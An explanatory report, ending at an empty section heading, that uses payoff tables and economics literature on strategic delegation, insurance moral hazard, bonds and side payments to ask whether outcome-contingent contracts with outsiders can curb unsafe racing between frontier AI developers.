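# Do contracts that pay insurers or auditors by outcome make races between AI developers more efficient?

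## What kind of race and what kind of contract are in question?

Companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, compete to deploy them first. Careful testing before release takes time, so a developer that cuts it short gains ground on its rivals, while much of the added risk falls on other people. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Three other industry leaders, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, recount the episode and identify an obstacle, which is that each company may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down.

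A government could hold every developer to the same pace. A developer could also bind itself through a private contract with an outsider, meaning a party that does not compete in the race, such as an insurer, auditor, investor or fund. This report covers contracts that pay the outsider according to how the deployment turns out.

It is not obvious that paying insurers or auditors by outcome would make races more efficient, because the same kind of contract can commit a developer to caution or to speed. An insurance policy discourages rushing if its premium rises when the developer cuts testing, but a fixed premium encourages rushing because the insurer pays for the accidents. An investor who is paid only if the developer deploys first has an incentive to push for speed. Rivals may also react to any contract a developer signs.

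### Two developers, two choices

Suppose developers A and B are each about to deploy a system, and each chooses to be careful or fast. A careful deployment causes an accident with probability 10%, and a fast one with probability 40%. Each accident costs the public 10, in arbitrary units such as billions of dollars. The social total is the developers' combined earnings minus the expected harm to the public.

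| Choices | A earns | B earns | Expected harm to the public | Social total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| A fast, B careful | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| A careful, B fast | 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Both fast | 3 | 3 | 8 | −2 |

A earns 8 by going fast and 6 by being careful if B is careful, and 3 by going fast and 1 by being careful if B goes fast. A therefore earns 2 more by going fast whatever B does, and B's payoffs follow the same pattern. So both go fast and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

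Each time a developer switches from careful to fast, it gains 2, its rival loses 5 and the expected harm to the public rises by 3, so the total falls by 6. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) breaks down the pressure to race in a related way, separating the hazard that a laboratory imposes on others, the pull of the contest itself and the discounting of future gains.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. "Both fast" is the only one in the table. A developer that switched from fast to careful there would drop from 3 to 1, whereas either developer could go from 6 to 8 by switching to fast when both are careful.

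Contracts add an earlier stage to the game, since a developer signs first and deploys later. For games played in stages, economists usually look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every player's plan remains its best option at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Suppose A moves first while B watches, and B promises to be careful if A is. Once A has been careful, B earns 8 by breaking the promise and 6 by keeping it. A can foresee this, so A goes fast. The promise has no effect because it doesn't change what B earns from either choice, which a binding contract can do.

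"Efficient" can mean two things here. An outcome is efficient for developers if no other outcome makes one of them better off without making another worse off. Every outcome except "both fast" meets this standard, including the two lopsided ones, because any move away from 8 and 1 leaves the winner worse off. An outcome is socially efficient if it has the highest total of gains and losses to developers, outsiders and the public, and only "both careful" does. The two standards can conflict. If "both fast" had given each developer 7 instead of 3, both would have preferred it to "both careful", but the social total would have been 14 minus 8, or 6, compared with 10 for "both careful". A contract that helped them reach that outcome would benefit the developers and harm the public.

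Some formal models of the race leave out the public. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares the race with the choice of a social planner who adds up the payoffs of only the two racing players. Each player loses D if the deployment ends in ruin. The planner therefore counts a loss of 2D, and even a player that fully weighs its own loss deploys earlier than the planner would. Results of this kind concern efficiency among the racers, and they apply to society only if the racers' losses reflect everyone's.

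### How far the example can be trusted

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers that copy whichever behaviour is most successful. Unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the prize is close and unsafe developers work one and a half times as fast as safe ones, a dilemma arises only if the probability of a setback is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers learn to be safe without intervention. Below it, developers as a group do better by being unsafe, so enforcing safety lowers their welfare. The main welfare calculation again leaves out bystanders.

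A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that a high enough risk of catastrophe turns the race into a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other side shows it. Lowering the 8 in the table to 5 has this effect, because care becomes the best response to care while haste remains the best response to haste, giving two equilibria instead of one. By the post's arithmetic, if a player considers catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, a perceived 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to cause the switch. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about two rival countries, whose cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs of acceleration exceed the advantage of arriving first.

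Companies may also hold back in models that follow them over time. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed continuously and find that racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, pacing is the only one when risk is high, and both are possible in between.

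In a stag hunt, a contract only has to reassure each side that the other will hold back, while in a prisoner's dilemma it has to make rushing less rewarding. In all these models, the racers show restraint because a disaster would ruin them. Insurers and auditors, however, deal mostly with accidents that the developer survives and that harm other people. For those accidents, the prisoner's dilemma is the safer assumption.

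The table is also restrictive in that B's best choice is the same whatever A does, so A's caution alone does not change what B does. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models developers who divide their resources between speed and safety and respond to their rivals' choices. According to the University of Chicago's summary of that work, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, one company's credible commitment to caution should lead its competitors to slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off. By the same reasoning, a credible commitment to speed could make them all speed up.

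### Who gains when something goes wrong

An outcome-contingent contract bases payments on what happens, such as whether an accident occurs or who deploys first, and not directly on effort. Paying by outcome is attractive because an outsider can often see an accident more easily than it can judge how hard a developer tried to prevent one.

Contracts that look alike can give the outsider opposite interests. The table below compares such contracts for one developer from the example, which faces a careful rival. The insurer covers the full 10 that the developer would owe for an accident. Under the bond, the developer forfeits 10 to the holder if an accident occurs. The auditor earns a bounty of 2 for each violation it finds and catches half of the fast deployments. The investor owns a tenth of the developer's earnings.

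| Outsider | Effect of an accident on it | Expects if the developer is careful | Expects if the developer is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurer | Loses 10 | Premium minus 1 | Premium minus 4 |
| Holder of a forfeited bond | Gains 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Auditor on a flat fee | None | The fee | The fee |
| Auditor paid per violation | None, but gains from finding a violation | 0 | 1 |
| Investor | None, unless it cuts the developer's profit | 0.6 | 0.8 |

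The bond and the insurance policy each transfer money from one party to the other, so they also shift the incentive to prevent accidents. The bond gives the developer a reason to be careful, because it expects to forfeit 4 if it is fast and 1 if it is careful, and the difference of 3 exceeds the 2 it gains by being fast. The bond's holder profits from accidents, which is awkward if the holder also helps decide how much testing is done.

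Insurance with a fixed premium can remove a developer's incentive to be careful. Suppose the law makes each developer pay 10 for every accident it causes. Careful deployment then has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, 5 rather than 4 against a careful rival and 0 rather than −1 against a fast one. If an insurer takes over the whole liability for a premium that is the same for careful and fast deployments, fast deployment again has a payoff 2 higher, and both developers return to it.

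This is moral hazard, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) defines as the weaker incentive to take care when risk passes to an insurer. The insurer would much rather pay out 1 than 4, and Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, lists ways it can act on that preference: deductibles, premiums based on each customer's risk, monitoring, and refusal to cover or to pay. Insurance makes developers more careful only if these tools increase care by more than the cover reduces it.

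An auditor on a flat fee has no such preference. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this criticism of proposals for private verifiers of AI safety, and contrasts them with car insurance. Car insurers pay for the harm that cars do, so they want accurate ratings, and they fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. A bounty gives the auditor a stake in the outcome, but an auditor paid only for violations earns nothing from a developer that behaves well.

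A contract's name can mislead readers about who bears the risk. A construction company's performance bond usually involves a surety, a firm that guarantees the bond and pays if the builder fails. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) classifies such arrangements by who bears the remaining risk, which in construction is the insurer or surety. The surety is therefore in the position of a liability insurer, and the client who receives the money is in that of the bondholder. For AI agents, the paper proposes a mix of escrow, collateral and underwriting, which spreads the risk over an underwriter and a pool of collateral.

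An existential catastrophe cannot usefully trigger a payment, because nobody would be left to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that a developer post capital before deployment and forfeit that capital if it deploys without independent safety certification, whether or not any harm follows. This contract is a borderline case under the definition, because the trigger is an observable act by the developer rather than an accident.

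### A fee is a transfer

A large fee for the outsider does not by itself make these contracts inefficient. Suppose that contracts with an outsider lead both developers to be careful, and that the outsider charges each of them 2.9. Each developer keeps 3.1, barely more than the 3 it would have earned in an unrestrained race, and the outsider receives 5.8 of the 6 that the developers gained between them. The division may be unfair, and developers may balk at it, but the social total is still 10 because the fee only transfers money from the developers to the outsider.

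A contract causes inefficiency when it changes behaviour for the worse. In the insurance case above, both developers were careful under liability alone, for a total of 10, but both rushed again once they had fixed-premium cover, for a total of −2. Society loses 12 whether the premium is high or low.

*Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, unrelated to AI, in which an outsider's offer can either preserve or reduce the total payoff. Two players, Row and Column, earn 10 each in the original game. An outsider then makes Row a binding offer that Row can either pay the outsider 3 or receive 2 from the outsider whenever Row chooses Top, an action Row would otherwise avoid. If Row pays, play continues as before, and Row ends up with 7, Column with 10 and the outsider with 3, which still adds up to 20. If Row refuses, the reward makes Top its best choice and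 Column adapts, so Row gets 6, Column gets 14 and the outsider loses 2, for a total of 18.

Row does better by paying, so it pays in the subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the outsider extracts 3 without wasting anything. But when Ramírez and colleagues simulated players that learn from experience instead of reasoning ahead, Row settled on refusing, which led to the branch where 2 units are lost. An outsider that relies on its customers to reason ahead may therefore cause losses it never intended.

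### What existing models leave out

A full answer would need a model with a race, an outsider under contract to the racers, and outcome-based pay for that outsider. No published model appears to combine all three. The closest is *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), in which developers race under the supervision of private regulators whose pay can depend on whether they catch or miss unsafe work. However, the government sets and pays these rewards, and developers must accept a regulator if they want to deploy, so no developer signs a contract in order to influence a rival.

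Other models instead lack an outsider that bargains for payment tied to the outcome. In Tan's race, a public authority imposes the forfeitable capital, and the custodian who holds it has no stake in the result. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) adds a voluntary intermediary to the same race, but the intermediary charges a fee for each deal it arranges between developers, regardless of how the deployment turns out. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman with a pledge to share extreme profits, but the money goes to good causes rather than to such an outsider.

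Most of the missing parts are in older work that has little to do with AI. Economists have studied strategic delegation, which means using a contract with an outsider to change one's own incentives and thereby change how rivals act. Legal scholars and economists have studied how liability insurance affects the care that insured parties take, and a separate body of research covers how to pay auditors. Assumptions about what rivals can observe and who bears the loss differ across these literatures, so a result from one may not hold under the assumptions of another.

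## How can a contract with an outsider change what rivals do?

A person can sometimes gain by giving up freedom of choice. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 won't convince a seller who knows the buyer would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

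The third party never negotiates with the seller and only has to be ready to collect, because the prospect of forfeiting the money changes the buyer's behaviour. The bet must be visible to the seller and hard to undo. Schelling warns that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

Schelling also describes a firm that sells an outsider the right to royalties on its output for a lump sum paid in advance. The royalties make every level of output unprofitable except the one the firm wants to commit to. The firm keeps the lump sum whatever it produces, so only the royalties affect its choices. Likewise, in all the contracts below, the contingent payment changes behaviour, while the upfront price determines how the parties divide the money.

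Insurance can also work this way. When two drivers dispute the right of way, Schelling suggests, the winner may be whoever "first becomes fully and visibly insured against all contingencies". That driver has no reason to avoid a crash, so the other must yield. This effect, moral hazard, is normally a defect of insurance, but here it is the reason to buy it. The other driver can't do the same, because no company would insure him once the first is covered.

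### Managers with a reason to compete harder

Economists turned this idea into the theory of strategic delegation in the 1980s. In their models, each firm's owner signs a public contract with a manager, and the managers then compete. John Vickers's 1985 model, as restated in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011), ties a manager's pay to profit plus an amount for each unit sold. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) uses a mix of profit and sales revenue. Unlike an insurer, the manager also makes the firm's decisions, but in both cases rivals respond to a change in the incentives of whoever decides.

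Suppose two firms sell the same product and choose their quantities, q₁ and q₂, at the same time. In units where market size minus cost is 1, each firm earns 1 − q₁ − q₂ on every unit it sells. Firm 1 maximises its profit by producing (1 − q₂)/2, so it cuts its output by half a unit for every unit its rival adds. If both firms maximise profit this way, each produces 1/3 and earns a profit of 1/9.

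Now suppose only firm 1's owner gives its manager a bonus of s per unit sold, and lowers the fixed salary so that total pay stays the same. The manager produces (1 + s − q₂)/2, and the owner's best choice of s is 1/4. Firm 1's output rises to 1/2, and firm 2 cuts its output from 1/3 to 1/4. The bonus is worth offering only because firm 2 produces less. If firm 2 had stayed at 1/3, the extra output would have lowered firm 1's profit.

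If both owners can offer bonuses, each tries to exploit the reaction of the other's manager. Firm 1's owner knows that manager 2 will produce (1 + s₂ − q₁)/2, so firm 1's most profitable output is q₁ = (1 − s₂)/2. If both bonuses equal s, each manager produces (1 + s)/3. This matches the output each owner wants when s is 1/5, and each firm then produces 2/5 and earns a profit of 2/25.

| Who offers a bonus | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
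|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 (0.111) | 1/9 (0.111) |
| Only firm 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 (0.125) | 1/16 (0.063) |
| Both | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/25 (0.080) | 2/25 (0.080) |

The owners face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by offering a bonus whether or not the other does, but when both offer one, both earn less than if neither had. Buyers benefit because total output rises from 2/3 to 4/5 and the price falls, so Fershtman and Judd count the result as a gain in efficiency. That conclusion doesn't carry over to AI developers who compete through haste, because more haste means more accidents for the public.

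The effect reverses when firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price. If one firm raises its price, its rival can profitably raise its own, so each owner gives its manager a contract that discourages sales and so leads the manager to set a higher price. Suppose each firm's sales equal 1 minus its own markup over cost, plus half its rival's markup. Without such contracts, both firms choose a markup of 0.67 and earn a profit of 0.444. With them, the markup rises to 0.73 and profit to 0.463, at the buyers' expense. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also finds that delegation moves firms that compete on quantity towards perfect competition and firms that compete on price towards collusion.

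Public contracts make competition more aggressive when rivals back off in response to aggression, and less aggressive when rivals match the behavior they see. AI developers could do either. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, they match each other's caution. But a developer might instead back off when a rival speeds up, because it would be ruined if both rushed.

Fershtman and Judd show that the distortion disappears as the number of quantity-setting firms grows without limit, so strategic delegation matters mainly in industries with few competitors. When two firms choose quantities one after the other, contracts can also change which firm earns more. Without bonuses, the first firm to move earns 1/8 and the second earns 1/16. In the model of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, where public contracts are signed beforehand, only the second firm offers a bonus. The first firm sees that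 its rival will be aggressive and produces less, so it earns 1/18 while the second earns 1/12.

### A contract that rewards haste

The hardening effect appears in a race if the payoffs are changed so that the developers earn nothing when both go fast. If both are careful, each earns 5. If only one goes fast, it earns 7 and the careful one earns 2. Each developer wants to do the opposite of its rival, which game theorists call a game of chicken. Without contracts, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one developer goes fast and the other is careful. In the third, each goes fast half the time and expects to earn 3.5.

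An outsider now agrees to pay A 6 if A deploys first. When both developers choose the same pace, each comes first half the time, so A expects to receive 3. The outsider expects A to go fast and B to yield, in which case it is certain to pay 6, so the fair fee is 6. A pays the fee in advance and can't recover it by being careful.

| Choices | A earns without the contract | A earns with it, after the fee | B earns |
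|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| A fast, B careful | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| A careful, B fast | 2 | −4 | 7 |
| Both fast | 0 | −3 | 0 |

A now does better by going fast whatever B does, by 5 if B is careful and by 1 if B is fast. B sees the contract and chooses to be careful, which gives it 2 instead of 0. A ends up with 7, and the outsider breaks even. Like Schelling's insured driver, A gains because it has removed its own reason to back down.

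Whether this harms society depends on what would have happened without the contract. With the accident risks of the running example, the social total is 8 when both developers are careful and 4 when only one goes fast. But both being careful was never an equilibrium here. If the developers would otherwise have chosen at random, the expected social total would have been only 2, because both would have rushed a quarter of the time, for a total of −8. The contract prevents both from rushing and secures the total of 4.

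But B could buy the same contract. If each signs without seeing the other's contract, both are committed to going fast and earn 0 from the race. The fair fee is then 3, and each gets 3 back on average, so each still ends with 0. If each had paid 6, expecting the other to yield, each would have lost 3. Schelling describes the same danger when two negotiators each mail a binding final offer before receiving the other's. Even when rivals can see each other's contracts, whoever signs first has the advantage, so the developers may race to sign.

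### A contract that rewards care

In the running example, a developer can commit to caution with the forfeited bond described earlier, losing 10 for each accident its own deployment causes. The outsider now pays the developer 1 upfront for the bond. That price is fair because the developer does turn out to be careful, so it expects to forfeit 1 rather than the 4 it would expect to forfeit if it were careless.

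| Choices | A earns without the bond | A earns with the bond |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 | 6 |
| A fast, B careful | 8 | 5 |
| A careful, B fast | 1 | 1 |
| Both fast | 3 | 0 |

With a payment of 10 per accident, being careful is now better for A by 1, whatever B does. Any payment above about 6.7 would be enough, because going fast gains A 2 but adds 30 percentage points to the risk of an accident. The bond works this simply only if the money goes to someone outside the race, since a rival that collected it would profit from A's accidents. Economists call an outsider who collects penalties a "budget breaker", an idea Baliga credits to Bengt Holmström's 1982 work.

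The bond doesn't change B's best choice, though, which is still to go fast. If only A signs, A earns 1 and B earns 8. Strategic delegation fails here because it depends on the rival reacting to the contract.

In a stag hunt, one contract can be enough to make both developers careful. The example becomes a stag hunt if the payoff for going fast against a careful rival is 5 instead of 8, as in the earlier variation. If A signs the bond and is sure to be careful, B gets 6 from being careful and 5 from going fast, so B is careful too. An outsider could also secure this result without spending anything. Suppose it promises 2.1 to any developer that is careful while its rival goes fast. Being careful against a fast rival then earns 3.1, just above the 3 from going fast, and being careful is already better against a careful rival. Both developers are therefore careful, and the outsider never pays.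 *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) explains that Monderer and Tennenholtz studied such promises under the name k-implementation.

Back in the prisoner's dilemma, both developers have to sign, and the decision to sign has the same structure as the race.

| Who signs the bond | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 6 |
| Only A | 1 | 8 |
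| Only B | 8 | 1 |
| Neither | 3 | 3 |

Whether or not its rival signs the contract, a developer earns more by not signing. It earns 8 instead of 6 if the rival signs, and 3 instead of 1 if the rival doesn't. So neither signs, even though the contract is fairly priced and each would earn 6 instead of 3 if both signed.

An all-or-nothing clause removes this problem by making each bond take effect only if the rival signs the same one. A developer that signs earns 6 if its rival signs and 3 if not, while one that refuses earns 3 either way, so signing can't hurt and may help. "Neither signs" remains a weak equilibrium, because a single signature has no effect, but it disappears if the developers sign in turn. Once A has signed, B earns 6 by signing and 3 by refusing. A can foresee this, so both sign, and the social total rises from −2 to 10.

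Michael Katz reached a similar conclusion about delegation contracts in 2006. According to Merzoni's *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* (2008), Katz shows that rivals cooperate if their contracts can refer to one another, because each delegate then punishes a rival and its delegate for signing the wrong contract. Merzoni considers such an open commitment to cooperate unrealistic for ordinary competing firms, whose cooperation would be collusion against their customers.

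The clause also gives every developer a veto, which matters when one of them expects to win. In the chicken variant, the same bond would make both developers careful and give each 5. If everyone already expects A to go fast and B to yield, A earns 7 and B earns 2 without any contract, so A refuses to sign. Signing would lose A 2 and gain B 3, so B could persuade A by paying it between 2 and 3. A deal with an outsider may therefore also need a payment between rivals. A newcomer that hasn't signed could still go fast while the signatories are committed to being careful.

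### How much delegation can achieve in theory

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) prove in *Observable Contracts* that if players act through delegates and everyone knows the contracts, every outcome that is efficient for the players can be the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. For two firms competing in quantities, the right contracts can therefore produce the largest possible joint profit, instead of leaving each firm with 2/25, which is less than it would earn without delegating.

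The proof uses target contracts. As Merzoni describes them, a delegate's pay depends on what its principal earns and stops rising once those earnings reach the cooperative level. In the running example, A's delegate would receive full pay if A earned at least 6, so it would gain nothing by going for 8. Merzoni notes that target contracts give a delegate the same pay for many different actions, so they fail when delegates prefer to exert less effort and their effort is hard to observe. A delegate facing a careful rival gets full pay whether it is careful or fast, so if care takes even slightly more work, it will choose to be fast.

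A later theorem also weakens the optimistic reading, because it shows that contracts can support inefficient outcomes. Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, study two principals who each make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to their own agent. The contracts can depend on both agents' actions, and they become public before the agents act. Everyone has the same information, and a court could verify what the agents did. Under these assumptions, contracts can support every individually rational outcome (one that gives each side at least what it could secure for itself), whether or not it is efficient. Fershtman and colleagues had covered only the efficient outcomes, and had also assumed that money enters each party's payoff separately from the actions taken.

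The quantity example shows why so many outcomes are possible. Let r be the amount by which each manager changes output when the rival's output rises by one unit. Each owner takes the other manager's reaction as given and picks the best point along it, so in a symmetric equilibrium each manager produces 1/(3 + r).

- With r = −1/2, each manager partly yields, and output is 2/5. Contracts that combine only profit and sales can't change this r, which is why Fershtman and Judd found a single outcome.
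- With r = 0, the managers don't react at all, and output is the ordinary 1/3. A contract that simply orders a manager to produce a fixed quantity has this effect.
- As r approaches 1, each manager comes close to matching the rival unit for unit. Output falls towards 1/4 and profit rises towards 1/8, the most that the firms can earn together.

Owners can vary r by tying a manager's pay to the rival's profit as well. Fershtman and Judd left such terms out partly because rewarding a manager for a competitor's profit might be illegal. The formula also implies that a contract would restrain a race if it made a developer match a rival's pace rather than yield to a fast rival, since yielding gives the rival a reason to be fast and matching removes it.

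Applied loosely to the running example, the broader theorem rules out the outcomes where only one developer is careful, since a developer can always secure 3 by going fast and won't accept 1. It still allows "both fast" as well as "both careful", so contracts make the good outcome possible but don't guarantee it.

### Paying the rival directly

A developer that wants to change what a rival does could pay the rival directly instead of contracting with an outsider. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who publicly commits to an action and also promises payments that depend on the outcome (outcome-conditional utility transfers).

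Suppose A is such a leader in the running example, able to commit and to pay. It could commit to being careful and pay B 2 to be careful too, which would leave A with 4. A does better by committing to go fast and paying B 2 to be careful. When A goes fast, B earns 1 by being careful and 3 by going fast, so a payment of 2 makes up the difference. A ends up with 6 and B with 3. The social total is 4, which is better than the −2 of an unrestrained race but far below 10.

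In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000), both players can make offers. In the opening example, two people, Row and Column, each decide whether to pay 5 for a unit of a public good. Each values the first unit at 4 and the second at 3, whoever pays. Together they do best if both contribute, but each prefers to leave it to the other. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, contributing becomes a best response for both, which seems to solve the problem.

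It isn't, because Row can gain by changing its promise. While Column's promise of 2 stands, Row offers Column slightly more than 1, say 1.1, for every contribution either of them makes.

| Who contributes | Original payoffs (Row, Column) | Each pays 2 for the other's contribution | Row switches to 1.1 per contribution by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Only Row | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
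| Only Column | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Row has made its own contribution expensive, so it will never contribute. Column knows this and contributes alone for a gain of 0.1. Row's payoff rises from 2 to 2.9, while their combined payoff falls from 4 to 3. Since either player could do this, the efficient pair of promises is not an equilibrium.

Jackson and Wilkie generalize this reasoning into a test based on each player's solo payoff, which is what the player could secure if only it could make promises. In a two-player game, an equilibrium survives the introduction of side payments if and only if it gives each player at least its solo payoff. In the public-goods game, each solo payoff is 3, and no outcome gives both players 3. In the running example, mutual care barely passes a slightly extended version of the test, because it gives each developer 6, exactly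 its solo payoff (the amount A earned above as leader). If going fast against a careful rival earned 8.5 instead of 8, the solo payoff would be 6.5, and direct payments could no longer reliably support mutual care.

Side payments can even destroy an efficient equilibrium that already exists. In another of Jackson and Wilkie's games, the players can earn 2 each at an equilibrium, but one other outcome gives Row 3 and Column nothing, and another gives Column 3 and Row nothing. Either player can force the outcome it prefers by penalising its own other choices and offering the other player a small payment for the right response. Each player's solo payoff is therefore 3, more than the 2 it earns at the efficient equilibrium, so that equilibrium doesn't survive.

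Jackson and Wilkie stress that delegation differs from side payments between players. A contract with a delegate changes only the signer's own incentives, and any money goes to or comes from someone outside the game, whereas a side payment can also bribe the other player. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that where side payments fail, people can be expected to turn to other arrangements, including bonding agents and limits on the contracts allowed.

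Geffner and colleagues accept that unlimited promises can backfire. In their version of chicken, the total payoff is highest, at 3, when Row swerves and earns 1 while Column drives straight and earns 2. Suppose Row promises to pay Column 20 if that happens. Row would then lose heavily by swerving while Column drives straight, so Row drives straight and Column swerves. Row's payoff rises to 2, Column's falls to 0, and the total falls to 2. Row never pays the 20. The promise has the same effect as the outsider's prize for deploying first in the chicken variant, but needs no outsider.

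Their remedy is to make commitments small and gradual. In each round, players publicly add binding promises up to a fixed limit, and the process continues only if everyone agrees. Otherwise they play the game with the promises made so far. Geffner and colleagues prove that if the limit is small enough, this procedure can reach any division of the highest possible total that gives every player more than the original equilibrium did. The original equilibrium must survive small changes in payoffs, as most do. If a player tries to exploit the process, it ends, and the others fall back on the old equilibrium or one close to it, because a single small promise cannot overturn it.

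The procedure can also work when players only promise to give up money, as long as some outcome is better for all of them. Developers give up the money they pay to an outsider, so this result applies to contracts with outsiders. In the running example, each developer could promise in every round to forfeit another 0.1 to an outsider if it goes fast while its rival is careful. After 21 rounds, a developer earns 5.9 by going fast against a careful rival, less than the 6 it earns by being careful. If a developer cheats or refuses to continue before then, they return to the race in which both earn 3. "Both fast" is still an equilibrium after the last round, so each developer still has to expect the other to be careful.

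Geffner and colleagues also consider a simpler safeguard, in which a single player's vote can cancel all the promises before play begins. They judge it unrealistic because it lets players void one another's binding contracts. An all-or-nothing clause doesn't require that power because each developer writes the condition into its own contract, but someone must be able to verify what the rival has signed.

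## Does the contract still work if rivals cannot see it or the parties can rewrite it?

Most of the contracts described so far work only if rivals can read them and the parties cannot change them. But Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, note that outsiders cannot see the contracts behind most real transactions, and the parties can usually amend them whenever both agree. The parties might also leave the public contract in place and cancel its effect with a secret payment.

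### Contracts that rivals cannot see

In the earlier example of two firms choosing quantities, a public bonus of 1/4 per unit led firm 1 to produce 1/2 and firm 2 to cut back to 1/4. Suppose firm 2 can't see the bonus but expects it, and so produces 1/4. Firm 1's owner does better by dropping the bonus. The manager then produces 3/8, and profit rises from 1/8 (0.125) to 9/64 (0.141). Firm 2 can work this out in advance, so it doesn't cut its output, and both firms produce 1/3 as if there were no contracts.

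*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) proves a general version of this result. A rival can't react to a contract it can't see, so the signer chooses the contract that suits it best given what the rival will do anyway. Secret contracts therefore leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. The result requires everyone to know that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between the signer and its agent, such as getting the agent to work hard. It also requires the signer and agent to have the same preferences over income and effort.

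Under these conditions, secret contracts can't prevent "both fast" in the running example, because it is the only Nash equilibrium there.

Katz adds that the conditions typically fail in practice. When they do, terms that the parties include only to share risk or give the agent incentives can also commit the signer, even if nobody else sees them.

Insurance may fall under this exception. A developer buys insurance to reduce its financial risk, and an insurer that can't see how carefully the developer tests will want the developer to bear part of each loss. Neither reason depends on rivals, so a rival can predict the terms without reading the policy. Suppose developers owe 10 for each accident, and everyone knows that insurers leave the customer to pay 7 of it. Going fast gains a developer 2 but adds 2.1 to its expected uninsured losses, so a rival can infer that an insured developer will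 be careful. If insurers usually covered the full loss for a fixed premium, the rival would infer that an insured developer will go fast.

### Secret threats and secret promises

Koçkesen and Ok find that secret contracts can also matter in games where one side moves after the other. They assume that a rival can see whether someone has hired an agent, but not the terms of the contract.

In their example, a proposer can make a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder acting alone would accept $1, so the proposer makes the low offer. But the responder could hire an agent and pay it only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. A proposer that sees the agent but not the contract will make the high offer if it believes there is at least an 80% chance that the contract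 pays this way.

Koçkesen and Ok consider that belief reasonable, because nobody would pay an agent just to accept the low offer. In another equilibrium, the responder hires no one because the proposer would assume that the terms were weak. Ruling it out requires an extra assumption about how people interpret an unexpected move. The experimental evidence is unclear. Koçkesen and Ok report that Fershtman and Gneezy's 2001 bargaining experiment did not really match any of the theories, although its rules differed from those of the game they analyze. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) extends the theoretical result to games in which both players can sign contracts.

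The tough agent never has to refuse a low offer. A secret contract can support a threat like this, which the signer won't have to carry out, but not a promise that the signer will have to keep at a loss, because the signer would do better by secretly leaving that promise out.

Suppose that in the running example developer B chooses its pace after seeing developer A's choice. B would like to promise to be careful if A is careful. A public contract could make this promise credible by requiring B to forfeit 10 per accident, but only if A had been careful. B would then match A's pace, A would choose to be careful, and both would earn 6. If the contract is secret, B would rather leave it unsigned and go fast against a careful A, which earns B 8. A expects this and goes fast.

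In the chicken variant, B instead wants to threaten to go fast whatever A does. The prize of 6 for deploying first gives B a reason to carry out that threat. If A believes that B has signed this contract, A is careful and B earns 7. B has no reason to drop the contract secretly, because going fast is its best response to a careful rival even without the prize. In these two games, secrecy therefore undermines only the contract that rewards care.

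### Rewriting after the rival has moved

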